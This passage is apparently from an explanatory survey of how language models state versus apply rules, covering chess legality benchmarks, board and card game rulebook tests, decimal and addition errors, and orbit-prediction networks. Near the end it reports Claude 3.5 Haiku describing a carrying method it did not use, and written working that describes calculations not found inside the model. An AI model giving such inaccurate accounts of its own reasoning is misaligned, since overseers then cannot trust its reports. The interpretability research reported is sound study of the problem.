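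2. **Look for check.** White's queen attacks along row 8. Nothing stands on d8, e8 or f8, so Black is in check.
3. **Try to capture the attacker.** No black piece can reach c8.
4. **Try to block the attack.** No black piece can reach d8, e8 or f8.
5. **Try to move the king.** Black's own pawns occupy f7 and h7, and White's queen attacks f8. The queen will also attack h8 once the king leaves g8, because only the king is in the way. No white piece attacks g7.

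Black's only legal move is therefore king to g7.

A model can go wrong at every step. If it miscounts the empty squares in step 1, it may apply every rule correctly to the wrong board. If it skips step 2, it may play queen to h2, which would be checkmate if Black's own king were safe. In step 4, it might move the rook to b8, which attacks White's queen but does not come between the queen and the king. In step 5, it might choose h8 because the king still shields that square.

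Black has 42 moves that fit the way the pieces move, but 41 of them are illegal because they leave the king in check. In most positions where the king is not in check, most such moves are legal, so a model that doesn't account for check usually still plays a legal move.

### A misread board

An illegal move doesn't show which of these steps failed. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests many of the steps separately. Of its 50 tasks, 11 "structural" ones cover the basic rules and the state of the board, with 100 questions each. In one task, the model lists every piece in a FEN string. In others, it names the piece giving check, lists all the legal moves, or works out the position after a sequence of up to 15 moves.

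With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 got 97% of the structural questions right. The marking was strict: a list of legal moves with one missing counted as wrong. A model that didn't know the rules or often lost track of the pieces could not have achieved this score. Even if all of GPT-5's mistakes had been in the three tasks that involve following a sequence of moves, it would have got about 89% of those questions right.

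The positions came from real games and puzzles, so this result is compatible with GPT-5's illegal moves in random positions. Together, the two studies suggest that GPT-5 has learned the rules of chess but sometimes misapplies them, or misreads the board, in positions unlike those people play.

Some of the mistakes GPT-5 did make on the wider benchmark were clear misreadings of the board. One question asked for skewers, in which a piece attacks a valuable enemy piece with a less valuable one behind it. Row 6 of the board was `p2bp1Np`, where the 1 is an empty square on f6 and the N is a white knight on g6. GPT-5 put the knight on f6, as if it had skipped the 1. It then reported a skewer through f6, correctly applying the definition to a board it had misread.

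If misreading is a common cause of errors, models should do better when the prompt lists where each piece stands. Wen and colleagues tried this with two weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score on the whole benchmark rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 24.1% to 31.0%. The list only repeats information already in the FEN string, so the models benefited from not having to decode the string.

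However, up to 2.9 points of the gain may come from copying, because one of the tasks asks for exactly the list given in the prompt. Most of the remaining errors may not involve the rules, since the benchmark also tests tactics, judgement of positions and chess commentary.

Hu and colleagues tested for the same problem with illegal positions. They used a program to generate 500 of them, including positions with two white kings, no black king, or a white pawn on row 1, where white pawns can never be. They asked six models to evaluate each position, but to check for violations first and leave the evaluation blank if they found any. The prompt listed several common violations.

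| Model | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 74.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 44.2% |

In one position with a white pawn on g1, DeepSeek Chat gave White a winning score and reported no problem. The prompt had just told it to look for pawns on the first row, so the error can't have come from not knowing the rule. It must have misread the position or failed to carry out the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one of the six models that reasoned before answering, which may have helped, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. Kimi's rate would be 80.6% without the 41 requests that failed for technical reasons.

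Another test in the paper provides better evidence of misreading. The researchers rotated 500 legal positions without pawns by 180 degrees, so that a piece on a1 moved to h8. The rotated positions were also legal, because pawns are the only pieces that can move in just one direction.

The six models left the evaluation blank for 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions they saw in total, compared with 355 before rotation. In 1,324 of the 1,367 cases, they called the position illegal or impossible, and in 818 they gave the reason that one side had more than one king. The models were right that a side can't have two kings, but each side always had exactly one.

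The false alarms also make the rejection rates harder to interpret, since a model that calls many positions illegal will catch more of the illegal ones by chance. DeepSeek Chat evaluated 279 of the 500 illegal positions as if they were legal, but it also refused to evaluate at least one of the two legal positions in 210 of the 500 rotation pairs.

Misreading the board might also explain why GPT-5 at moderate effort had trouble mainly with check. A model that overlooks a distant enemy rook will usually still make a legal move, unless that rook is attacking its king. The model could also make the same errors if it read the board correctly but didn't test for check. Pleiss and colleagues did not analyse the models' reasoning, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Repeating the test on the random positions with a full list of pieces in the prompt would help to distinguish them.

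### Playing from a list of legal moves

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, let more than 50 models look up the legal moves instead of working them out. On each turn, a model could ask the software for the current board or the list of legal moves, or make a move. Each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. A model lost the game if it failed three times in a row to give a valid response or went ten exchanges with the software without making a move.

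Models that did not reason first lost an average of 71.9% of their games through failures that included badly formed commands and repeated illegal moves, even though they could have asked for a list of legal moves and copied one. Reasoning models lost 24.4% of their games this way. Because badly formed commands are counted along with illegal moves, these figures do not measure how well the models knew the rules.

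Models that played legally did not always play well. GPT-4o never lost a game through an invalid response, but it drew 90% of its games against the random opponent and won only 3.3%. Only o3 at medium effort won all its games.

The researchers then varied the input to two reasoning models, both at low effort. The scores in the table count a win as 100%, a draw as 50% and a loss as 0%.

| What the model receives | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
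|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board on request, no list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Board and legal moves always in the prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |

Grok 3 Mini's score fell by 25 points when it could no longer request the list of legal moves, so it seems to have relied partly on the software. o4-mini's score rose by 13 points, but with only 30 games in each condition, that is four extra wins and may be chance. However, o4-mini did better still when the list was always in the prompt, which suggests that it had trouble requesting the list rather than using it.

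o4-mini's 86.7% without a list also shows that it could usually find a legal move within the attempts it had. It did not have to remember the game, because it could ask for the current board on every turn.

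## Card and board games: reciting and following a rulebook

Chess has few rules compared with many modern games. The comprehensive rules of Magic: The Gathering, a trading card game, are about 200 pages long. *AI solutions for drafting in Magic* (2020) notes that every significant tournament employs judges because players so often misunderstand the rules, and that checking whether a single action is legal can be hard even for a computer.

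*Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (2026) summarizes the basic game, which is simpler. Each player starts with 20 life and tries to reduce the opponent's to 0. Players put down at most one land per turn, and lands produce the mana needed to cast spells. Some spells are creatures, which can attack the opponent or block the opponent's attackers. Most of the difficulty comes from the cards, many of which have text that adds to the general rules or makes exceptions to them.

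Working out how two cards affect each other takes a general rule as well as a memory of their text. Magic already had more than 17,000 cards in 2020, which makes over 144 million possible pairs, so nobody can have written down an answer for each one.

### Answering from memory

In an early, informal trial described in Digital Trends' *I brought ChatGPT to the board game world*, the journalist Jon Martindale quizzed a pre-GPT-4 version of ChatGPT about games he owned. It accurately gave the statistics of some monsters in Kingdom Death: Monster. For Quest for El Dorado, it described well how players get cave tokens but was very wrong about the cost.

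ChatGPT correctly said that a player of Twilight Imperium, a long game of space conquest, could not take a home system, but it wrongly explained that ships could not move there. According to Martindale, the real reason is that the player can't invade it. Anyone who relied on ChatGPT's explanation would forbid a legal move. Grading only the verdict would miss the error.

Martindale asked ChatGPT where the rulebook for another game, War of the Ring, covered a point. ChatGPT gave a worse account of the rule than before and cited a page on a different subject.

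Some wrong rulings come from wrong facts. Daily Illuminator's *Clear, Detailed, And Wrong* (2023), a blog post from the publisher of the card game Munchkin, reports that ChatGPT got all five questions about the game wrong. In the published example, ChatGPT invented the text of a card called Kneepads of Allure. A model that doesn't know a card's text can't rule on it reliably, even if it knows the general rules.

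To find a gap between facts and rules, a tester needs a case where the model quotes the cards correctly. The following example is constructed, but it uses two real Magic cards:

- **Colossal Dreadmaw** is a creature that deals 6 damage. It has *trample*, which lets an attacker deal its excess damage to the opposing player when a creature blocks it.
- **Basilisk Collar** gives the creature that wears it *deathtouch*, which means that any amount of damage it deals to a creature is enough to destroy that creature. (The Collar has a second effect that doesn't matter here.)

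Suppose the Dreadmaw attacks and the opponent blocks with a creature with 5 toughness, which means it normally takes 5 damage to destroy. How much damage can the Dreadmaw deal to the opponent?

1. An attacker with trample must first assign lethal damage to the blocker. It can assign the rest to the player.
2. Without the Collar, lethal damage is 5, so 1 point is left for the player.
3. With the Collar, a single point counts as lethal damage because the Dreadmaw has deathtouch. That leaves 5 points for the player.

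A model could quote both cards correctly and still answer 1, because it takes "lethal damage" to mean damage equal to the blocker's toughness. The definition of lethal damage is in the comprehensive rules, not on either card. One could ask the model how much damage an attacker with both abilities must assign to a blocker. Its answer would show whether it had misstated the rule or misapplied it.

Magic players have discussed trample and deathtouch for years, so a current model might remember the answer to a question about them. Questions about new cards avoid this problem. Magic Judges' *A Rules Quiz for Magic* (2026) has twenty multiple-choice questions about cards from a newly released set, in the style of judge organisations' certification tests. Apparently no one has published a comparison of how models do on such questions with and without the rules. One app, MTG Judge's *AI-Powered Rules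 Assistant*, gives a model the comprehensive rules and the relevant card data, but its maker acknowledges that the app is "not always correct".

Models do better on some simpler rulings. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a player's action in a horror role-playing game required a dice roll. When the player described the action plainly, GPT-5.5 was wrong 2.7% of the time and GPT-5 was wrong 9.9% of the time.

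### With and without the rulebook

Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, tested directly whether a rulebook helps. Their benchmark, LudoBench, has 638 questions about five board and card games. The simplest is Kingdomino, with a four-page rulebook that the researchers broke down into about 35 separate rules. The most complicated is Pax Renaissance, with 44 pages and about 247 rules. Each question comes with one or more images of a game in progress, and the questions fall into three tiers:

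- **Tier 1** asks what is in the image, such as how many crowns it shows. It requires no knowledge of the rules.
- **Tier 2** requires the model to apply one or more rules to the scene, for example to work out a player's score.
- **Tier 3** asks for the best result a player can reach in a few steps, such as the highest possible score by the end of the round.

Nine models answered every question in up to three conditions: with no rulebook, with the rulebook's text, and with images of its pages. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025. Three students who played games as a hobby also answered the questions and could consult the full rulebook.

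| Tier | Hobbyists | Average of nine models | Best model result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Reading the scene | 96.7% | 63% | About 76% |
| 2: Applying the rules | 89.1% | 36% | 75% (one game only) |
| 3: Finding the best result | 82.2% | 8% | Under 13% |

The best results for Tiers 1 and 3 are averages over all the games and rulebook conditions. The 75% for Tier 2 is the highest score for a single game and condition, which o3 achieved on Kingdomino with images of the rulebook. Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest model overall, and the only one to exceed 20% on any game in Tier 3.

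The human scores may be slightly too high. Experts wrote and answered the questions, and the researchers re-examined an answer only if a hobbyist disagreed. If both made the same mistake, it would have stayed in the answer key and counted as correct. But this can't explain a difference of more than 50 points on Tier 2.

The text rulebook helped every model, with gains of nearly 7% for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Images of the pages helped the GPT models but made the two Gemini 2.5 models worse. These averages understate how much a rulebook helps with rules questions, because nearly a third of the questions (Tier 1) don't depend on the rules. The models may also have known some of the rules already, since the games are well known. To reduce this effect, *Boardwalk* (2025), which had models program 12 board games from their written rules, removed the names of the games and their pieces.

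A closer analysis separates finding a rule from using it. Peper and colleagues took 30 Tier 2 questions about Pax Renaissance and checked whether GPT-4o found the relevant rule and whether it answered correctly. These counts come from their published breakdown:

| Rulebook | Found the rule | Found it and answered correctly | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 1 | 4 of 30 |
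| Text | 22 of 30 | 14 | 16 of 30 |
| Images | 27 of 30 | 15 | 15 of 30 |

GPT-4o answered four times as many questions correctly with the rulebook's text as without it, but it still got about half of them wrong. The cause of its errors also changed. Without a rulebook, it failed to find the right rule in 21 of its 26 wrong answers, while with images of the rulebook, it found the right rule in 12 of its 15 wrong answers. The sample is small, and GPT-4o is an old model, so newer models may well do better with the same rulebook.

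Many of these errors came from misreading the board. In one case, GPT-4o was asked how many blue "concessions" were on the map. It correctly explained that a concession is a blue pawn on a border between empires, but then listed four borders with blue pawns when the map had only two. Another question was about a symbol that the rulebook explains only with a picture, so the rulebook's text was not enough to answer it.

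A Kingdomino example is different, because the model read the board correctly. Players build a kingdom from squares of terrain, some of which have crowns. Matching squares that connect horizontally or vertically form a territory, which scores its number of squares multiplied by its number of crowns. The kingdom in the question had two territories with crowns:

- Five grassland squares with three crowns, which score 5 × 3 = 15.
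- One swamp square with two crowns, which scores 1 × 2 = 2.

The correct total is 17, but the model answered 11. It counted only three grassland squares, for a score of 3 × 3 = 9, and added 2 for the swamp. Peper and colleagues found that it had left out the grassland squares not directly next to a crowned square. A square belongs to a territory even if it connects to the crowns only through other squares, so the model should have counted them too.

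Several such errors can build up in Tier 3 questions. In one, o1 had to choose the domino that would add the most points to the same player's kingdom, with two bonus rules in force. One of them, Harmony, gives 5 points for a complete five-by-five grid. o1 described this bonus correctly but counted on getting it, though too few dominoes were left to fill the grid. It also put the player's current score at 36 instead of 17, and chose a domino that it said would raise the score to 57. The best choice was a different domino, which would have given a final score of 38.

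The models misread many of the scenes even in Tier 1, so LudoBench can't show how well they would apply the rules to a correct description of the board. Giving them the same positions in words would help test this, though a cluttered table is hard to describe completely.

### Ludo without a list of moves

*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026), a benchmark with almost the same name, gives the position as text. It tests models on Ludo, a race game in which each player has four pieces, rolls a die and chooses which piece to move. A six can bring a new piece onto the track, and a piece must reach the finish by an exact roll. The prompt gives the rules, the roll and the location of every piece, but not the legal moves. The model must name a piece and then give a reason.

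Given written rules for a simple game but no further instructions about how to play, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose illegal moves less than 1% of the time, even though both were far from the strongest models of 2026. The illegal-move rate was 4% for Qwen-Plus, 8% for Llama 4 Scout, 10% for Gemma 3 12B and about 40% for Qwen2.5 7B, one of the smallest models tested.

Almost all of the illegal moves behind Qwen-Plus's 4% came from positions testing one rule. The test had 40 positions in each of 11 categories. Qwen-Plus chose an illegal move in about 17 of the 40 positions that tested whether it would move a piece past the finish, but in only about one of the other 400. The full rules were in its prompt, so it didn't lack the information. Without those 40 positions, it would have appeared to have mastered the rules.

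Qwen2.5 7B made no illegal moves in three of the categories, but this is weak evidence that it understood the rules. In all three, the roll was a six, which makes almost any choice legal because the player can either bring out a new piece or move one already on the track.

The required format may have increased the number of errors. A model had to name its piece before giving a reason, so it could not first work through the legal moves in its answer. Jain and Kumar did not compare this with a format that put the reasoning first, so the size of any effect is unknown.

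### Simulating a turn of Magic

In Ludo, a model only has to choose a piece, and the benchmark supplies a new position for every question. A model that simulates a whole turn of Magic must also update the game state after each action. MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (2026) tests whether models can do this without a rules engine, ordinary software that determines which actions are legal and enforces them.

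The models had simple tools for managing the deck, such as ones to draw the top card, put a card on the bottom and shuffle. They had to combine these tools to carry out more complicated instructions. They had to keep track of everything else themselves, including which cards were in play and how much mana was left. GPT-5.5, at medium effort, judged whether the turns were legal and scored them.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort |
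|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 95.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 88.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | – | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | – | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | – | 60.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | – | 59.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.6 | 39.8 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ran at high effort, scored 12.8. All three models that ran at two settings did better with more effort.

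One of GPT-5.5's mistakes shows why a turn is hard to simulate. With an ability called *discover*, a player turns over cards from the top of the deck until a suitable one appears, casts that card or takes it into their hand, and puts the others on the bottom of the deck. GPT-5.5 left out the last step, though it reported the mistake itself. If nobody had corrected the deck, those cards would have been missing for the rest of the game, and even a correctly played later turn would have started from the wrong situation.

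These scores come from one developer's test, and GPT-5.5, the top scorer, was also the judge. Its score could be too high even if it didn't favour its own turns, because if it misunderstands a rule, it may break the rule when it plays and then miss the mistake when it judges. A model that followed the rule correctly might also lose points.

The order of the other models is also surprising. GPT-5.4-nano, which cost about one cent per turn, did better than the larger GPT-5.4-mini and far better than Claude Opus 4.8, which cost about 19 cents. It seems unlikely that the smallest of these models knows the rules of Magic best, so the scores probably depend partly on how reliably a model uses the tools, or on what GPT-5.5 counts as an error. A panel of Magic judges could test this by checking a sample of the turns.

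MTG Auto Deck also reports, as an impression from testing, that models were much better at judging whether a simulated turn was legal than at performing a legal turn. This is plausible, because a judge can check the recorded actions one at a time, while a player must choose each action and update the game state correctly. Measuring the difference would require turns that experts had already marked as legal or illegal.

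### What a rules engine leaves to the model

With a rules engine, a model no longer has to do most of the work of applying the rules. mage-bench's *About the Project* describes a benchmark in which models play Magic against each other through XMage, a program that runs the full game. XMage shows each model the current state and the available actions, the model chooses one, and XMage works out the result. XMage doesn't let a model play two lands in a turn, and it returns cards to the deck itself, so the model can't forget to.

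According to mage-bench's developer, "even frontier models play pretty bad Magic". Some of this weakness may come from the prompts, which contain no advice on strategy. The project also counts blunders automatically but warns that the count is unreliable.

Some bad moves may still come from a misunderstood rule. In the earlier example, suppose the opponent has 5 life left. Attacking with the Dreadmaw wins the game, because 5 points of damage get past the blocker. A model that expects only 1 point to get through might decide not to attack. The rules engine accepts that decision because it is legal, so the misunderstanding goes uncorrected and the game record shows only a missed win. To find the error, a tester would have to ask the model what it expected the attack to do.

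The ranking of the models may also change when software handles the rules. According to Feedbagel's *LLM Benchmark Results*, a digest of mage-bench's second season, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating of 36 models. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, came near the bottom of MTG Bench. This would make sense if the Claude Opus models choose moves well but are poor at keeping track of the game. However, the two tests used different versions, and the season had only 214 games at that point. The ratings also compare models only with one another, so the top model could still be weak by human standards.

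Software can't help a model that has trouble using it, as many models did in chess, and few tabletop games have a complete rules engine in the first place. Publishers release thousands of these games each year, and people mainly play them away from computers. When a game has no complete engine, a written rulebook is often the only help available.

A model with a rulebook may still play much worse than an experienced person. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played an introductory part of Earthborne Rangers, a complex and fairly obscure card-based game, 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could take notes between attempts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all achieved far fewer objectives than an expert, who achieved 20 out of 21, and they showed very little sign of improving.

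Much of the difference came from how they handled fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out, so a player who takes less fatigue has more rounds to reach objectives. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, and random play took 3.5. The two models often pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that caused fatigue, a tactical error that a model can make without breaking any rules.

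A detailed strategy guide helped the models achieve 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Epoch AI later reported a larger improvement from a guide with more specific, step-by-step instructions. The comparison with people is rough because the human score comes from one expert's recollection of a single good playthrough. Epoch AI expects the models to beat many newcomers, who it guesses would achieve 0 to 8 objectives at first.

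Training may improve how well a model applies rules it has just been given, which neither a rulebook nor a rules engine changes. Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025), in *LLM Game Rule Understanding Through Out-of-Distribution Fine-Tuning*, generated questions about many variants of solitaire and trained models on the questions and explained answers. The models improved on those variants and on variants left out of the training. They could not have memorised the rules of the unseen variants from this training, so at least part of the improvement must have carried over from one set of rules to another. All the games were forms of solitaire, however, so the result does not show whether the same training would help with a game as different as Magic.

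## Arithmetic and planetary motion: the rule stated and the rule followed

A model that misplays a card game may have misread the table rather than got a rule wrong. A sum has less to misread, because the whole problem fits on one line. Researchers who study arithmetic and orbits have also gone beyond checking answers, by tracing the calculations inside a network as it adds and by searching for the formula that best fits a network's predictions. Either method can reveal the rule a model follows, which may differ from the rule it states.

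### Explaining how to compare 9.9 with 9.11

To compare two decimals, we line up the decimal points and read the digits from left to right until two differ. 9.9 and 9.11 first differ in the tenths place, where 9 is greater than 1, so 9.9 is greater than 9.11.

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and GPT-4o (2024) both described this procedure correctly but at other times said that 9.11 was greater than 9.9. Claude reasoned that 90 is more than 11, which is true but shows that 9.9 is greater. It also gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. A pupil could get 0.21 by borrowing 1 to subtract the decimals and then forgetting to take it from the whole numbers. GPT-4o justified its answer by citing software version numbers, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

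Each model misapplied a rule it could state, much as models in the potemkin tests misused concepts they had defined. But Claude also compared the same two numbers correctly when it used them to illustrate the procedure, so it could carry out the steps, and whether it did depended on what it was asked. Zhang offers the example only as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

He calls the pattern "computational split-brain syndrome", after patients who can describe an action but not perform it. He attributes it to how language models are built and trained, and believes that scaling, better data and cleverer prompts will not remove it. He supports this with claims about representation, computation, and a disconnect between instruction and execution.

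### Representation, computation and the disconnect

A network first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training settles on the embedding that gives the lowest total penalty over all the contexts where the token occurs. The string "9.11" occurs in dates and version numbers as well as in sums. Zhang argues that its embedding is therefore a compromise, and that the network can't reliably strip away the other meanings and treat it as a plain number.

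His evidence comes mainly from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023. After "9.11 is a", it continued with words such as "day" and "tragedy", while after "9.9 is a" it continued with words such as "number" and "decimal". Its embeddings also failed to keep numbers in order. For example, "10" was closer to "1" than to "9". (Zhang adds that "6" was closer to "10" than to "7", but the distances he gives, 0.59 and 0.40, show the reverse.)

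Many people who can compare decimals would also continue "9.11 is a" with "day". The later layers of the network adjust an embedding to fit the surrounding text. The prompts contained no arithmetic, so they don't show how the model treats "9.11" when asked which number is greater.

The claim about computation concerns those later layers. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, attention gathers information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network then transforms it. Suppose the prompt is "43 × 78 =". According to Zhang, attention can only form weighted averages of what it finds, so it can put together the request "multiply 43 by 78" but not the result. The feed-forward networks have to supply 3,354. The kind he analyses computes

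*W*₂ · ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and training sets the *W*s and *b*s. The graph of such a function consists of flat pieces, while the graph of multiplication is curved, so no network of this kind can multiply exactly. Zhang concludes that training fills these networks with memorised pairs of questions and answers.

The mathematics is correct, but a model only has to produce the right digits, not trace a curve. Straight lines joining the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) give the exact square of every whole number from 0 to 3. Zhang could reply that a line drawn through each answer is just a memorised table, but a network has many layers, so it can split a large problem into small ones whose answers do fit in a table, as people do when they multiply digit by digit.

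Zhang also argues from complexity theory that a transformer answering in one step can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, and that multiplication lies outside this class. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve for inputs of any length, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. The claim about multiplication is wrong, because multiplying two whole numbers is a standard example of a problem in TC⁰.

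Addition is a more direct test. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a model that was trained to add and reached 99.9999% accuracy. The researchers found a circuit, a group of connected neurons, for each special case they had identified, and the circuits shared intermediate results. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that transformers cannot learn a procedure for arithmetic. Zhang does expect models trained only on arithmetic to avoid the problem of competing meanings. But if they do, the problem comes from the mixture of text that ordinary models are trained on, not from the architecture alone.

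The claim that a model's explanations are disconnected from its answers starts from the training penalty, which doesn't require the model to work out 23 × 17 by the method it gives for long multiplication. To look for a separation inside a model, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an explanation of the procedure, an equation such as 56 × 76 = 4256, and a word problem, such as one about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the representations of the explanations clustered together, away from those of the equations and word problems.

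His point about the penalty is sound, but the clusters are weak evidence for it. Explanations differ from completed sums in style and content, so a network would probably represent them differently even if it used its explanations when it calculated. To show that the separation causes mistakes, an experimenter would have to alter the representations and see whether the answers changed.

### When the model can write or use a calculator

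Zhang analyzes only models without external tools or explicit reasoning aids. He thinks reasoning models probably face similar limits but leaves testing this to future work. Many current models reason before they answer, and many can run a program or a calculator, so people often use models that his analysis doesn't cover.

Writing out steps helps because a network can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token. A model that writes 23 × 10 = 230, then 23 × 7 = 161, then 230 + 161 = 391 replaces one hard step with easier ones and can read its earlier results. Zhang cites a proof that a transformer with *T* intermediate steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size *T* can. He also acknowledges that reasoning models can solve a puzzle that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus often got wrong: if Alice has four sisters and one brother, how many sisters does her brother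 have? The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister.

In Zhang's view, written steps and tools compensate for the fault without curing it. Written steps are certainly inefficient when the model does the arithmetic itself. By his estimate, multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes about 10² operations on an ordinary processor and 10¹² in a transformer. That is a good reason to give the model a calculator, but it doesn't show that a model that works through the steps has failed to follow the rule, since people who need a pencil for long multiplication can still do it.

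The chess results are also evidence against a limit that reasoning can't overcome, since moderate reasoning effort eliminated GPT-5's illegal moves in near-familiar positions, though not in random ones. We can't tell from Zhang's measurements whether scale helps, because they come mostly from one model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), although he saw similar embeddings in Qwen and Mistral models. To find out, someone would need to compare small models with large ones. His argument does support the more modest conclusion that a model which can explain a procedure won't necessarily use it when it answers straight away.

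### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A model might also get the right answer by a different method from the one it describes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers without writing out any steps.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, built a stand-in for parts of the network out of 30 million "features". Each feature responds to something in the text, often something people can recognise, such as a number that ends in 9. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others. They checked such graphs by suppressing or swapping features in the original model and watching how its output changed.

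The researchers found that Claude used two main parallel pathways to add 36 and 59. One worked out the last digit, and the other estimated the size of the sum. The table compares these pathways with the method Claude described when the researchers asked how it got its answer.

| | Method Claude described | Method the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5 |
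| The rest | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92 |
| Answer | 95 | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 |

Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so in this simplified picture the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 92 gives 95, because it is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. An estimate of 89 would have given 85. The rough pathway therefore determines the tens digit without any step that carries the 1.

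Claude's answer was right, and the rule it stated was also right, since carrying is a correct way to add and gives 95. But Claude had used a different rule, so its account of its own method was false. This differs from the case of 9.9 and 9.11, where the answers were wrong.

To check that Claude had not changed methods between the bare sum and the conversation, the researchers traced the answer it gave just before it described carrying, and found the same features active. But they had asked it, "Briefly, how did you get that?", which can also be a request to justify an answer. A person who had added 36 and 60 and subtracted 1 might well reply with the method taught at school.

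Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process that adjusted the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the same explanation and adds that the model had no hints about how to add in its head, so it had to develop its own strategies. This supports Zhang's view that explaining and doing can be separate abilities, but it also shows that their being separate need not lead to mistakes. Ryle would probably not have found this strange, since he denied that people who do something skilfully must first consult a rule.

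The circuit is also relevant to Zhang's view that models store patterns and have no general procedure. It does contain a memorised table for adding two last digits, which many people have memorised too. But this table needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, whereas a table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000.

Claude also used the table in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, it had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 became active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which shows that the feature helped produce the answer. Zhang's clusters lack this kind of intervention.

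Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, found a similar reuse of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model converted August to 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 to February. It seems to have used the same internal "addition module" for several other tasks.

The tracing method has serious limits. It gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Even in those cases, they saw only a fraction of what the network was doing, so they can't rule out a carrying step that their tools missed. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method. This work makes the method more credible but does not by itself confirm the result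 about addition.

The result also applies only to sums done without written working. A model that writes out the columns can use the carried 1 it has written. But written working can misreport the model's computation too. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When Claude was given the cosine of a large number, its written working described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it inside the model.

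### A network that predicts orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it didn't explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from more general laws, including his law of gravity:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Doubling either mass doubles the force, and doubling the distance divides it by four.

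Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, as a language model predicts the next token.

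The network predicted orbits very well, even in solar systems it was not trained on. Its average squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet stays where it is. At 100 steps ahead, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues gave it new tasks with very little data and examined how it extrapolated, a method they call an inductive bias probe. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future path depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had organised its knowledge around this state should easily learn any simple quantity calculated from it. The researchers made 100 small datasets of such quantities, trained a separate copy of the network on each, and compared the predictions with those of an "oracle"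 that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The researchers also trained the network to predict the force of gravity. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then repeated the task on 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit the predicted forces in each of five samples, which they called galaxies.

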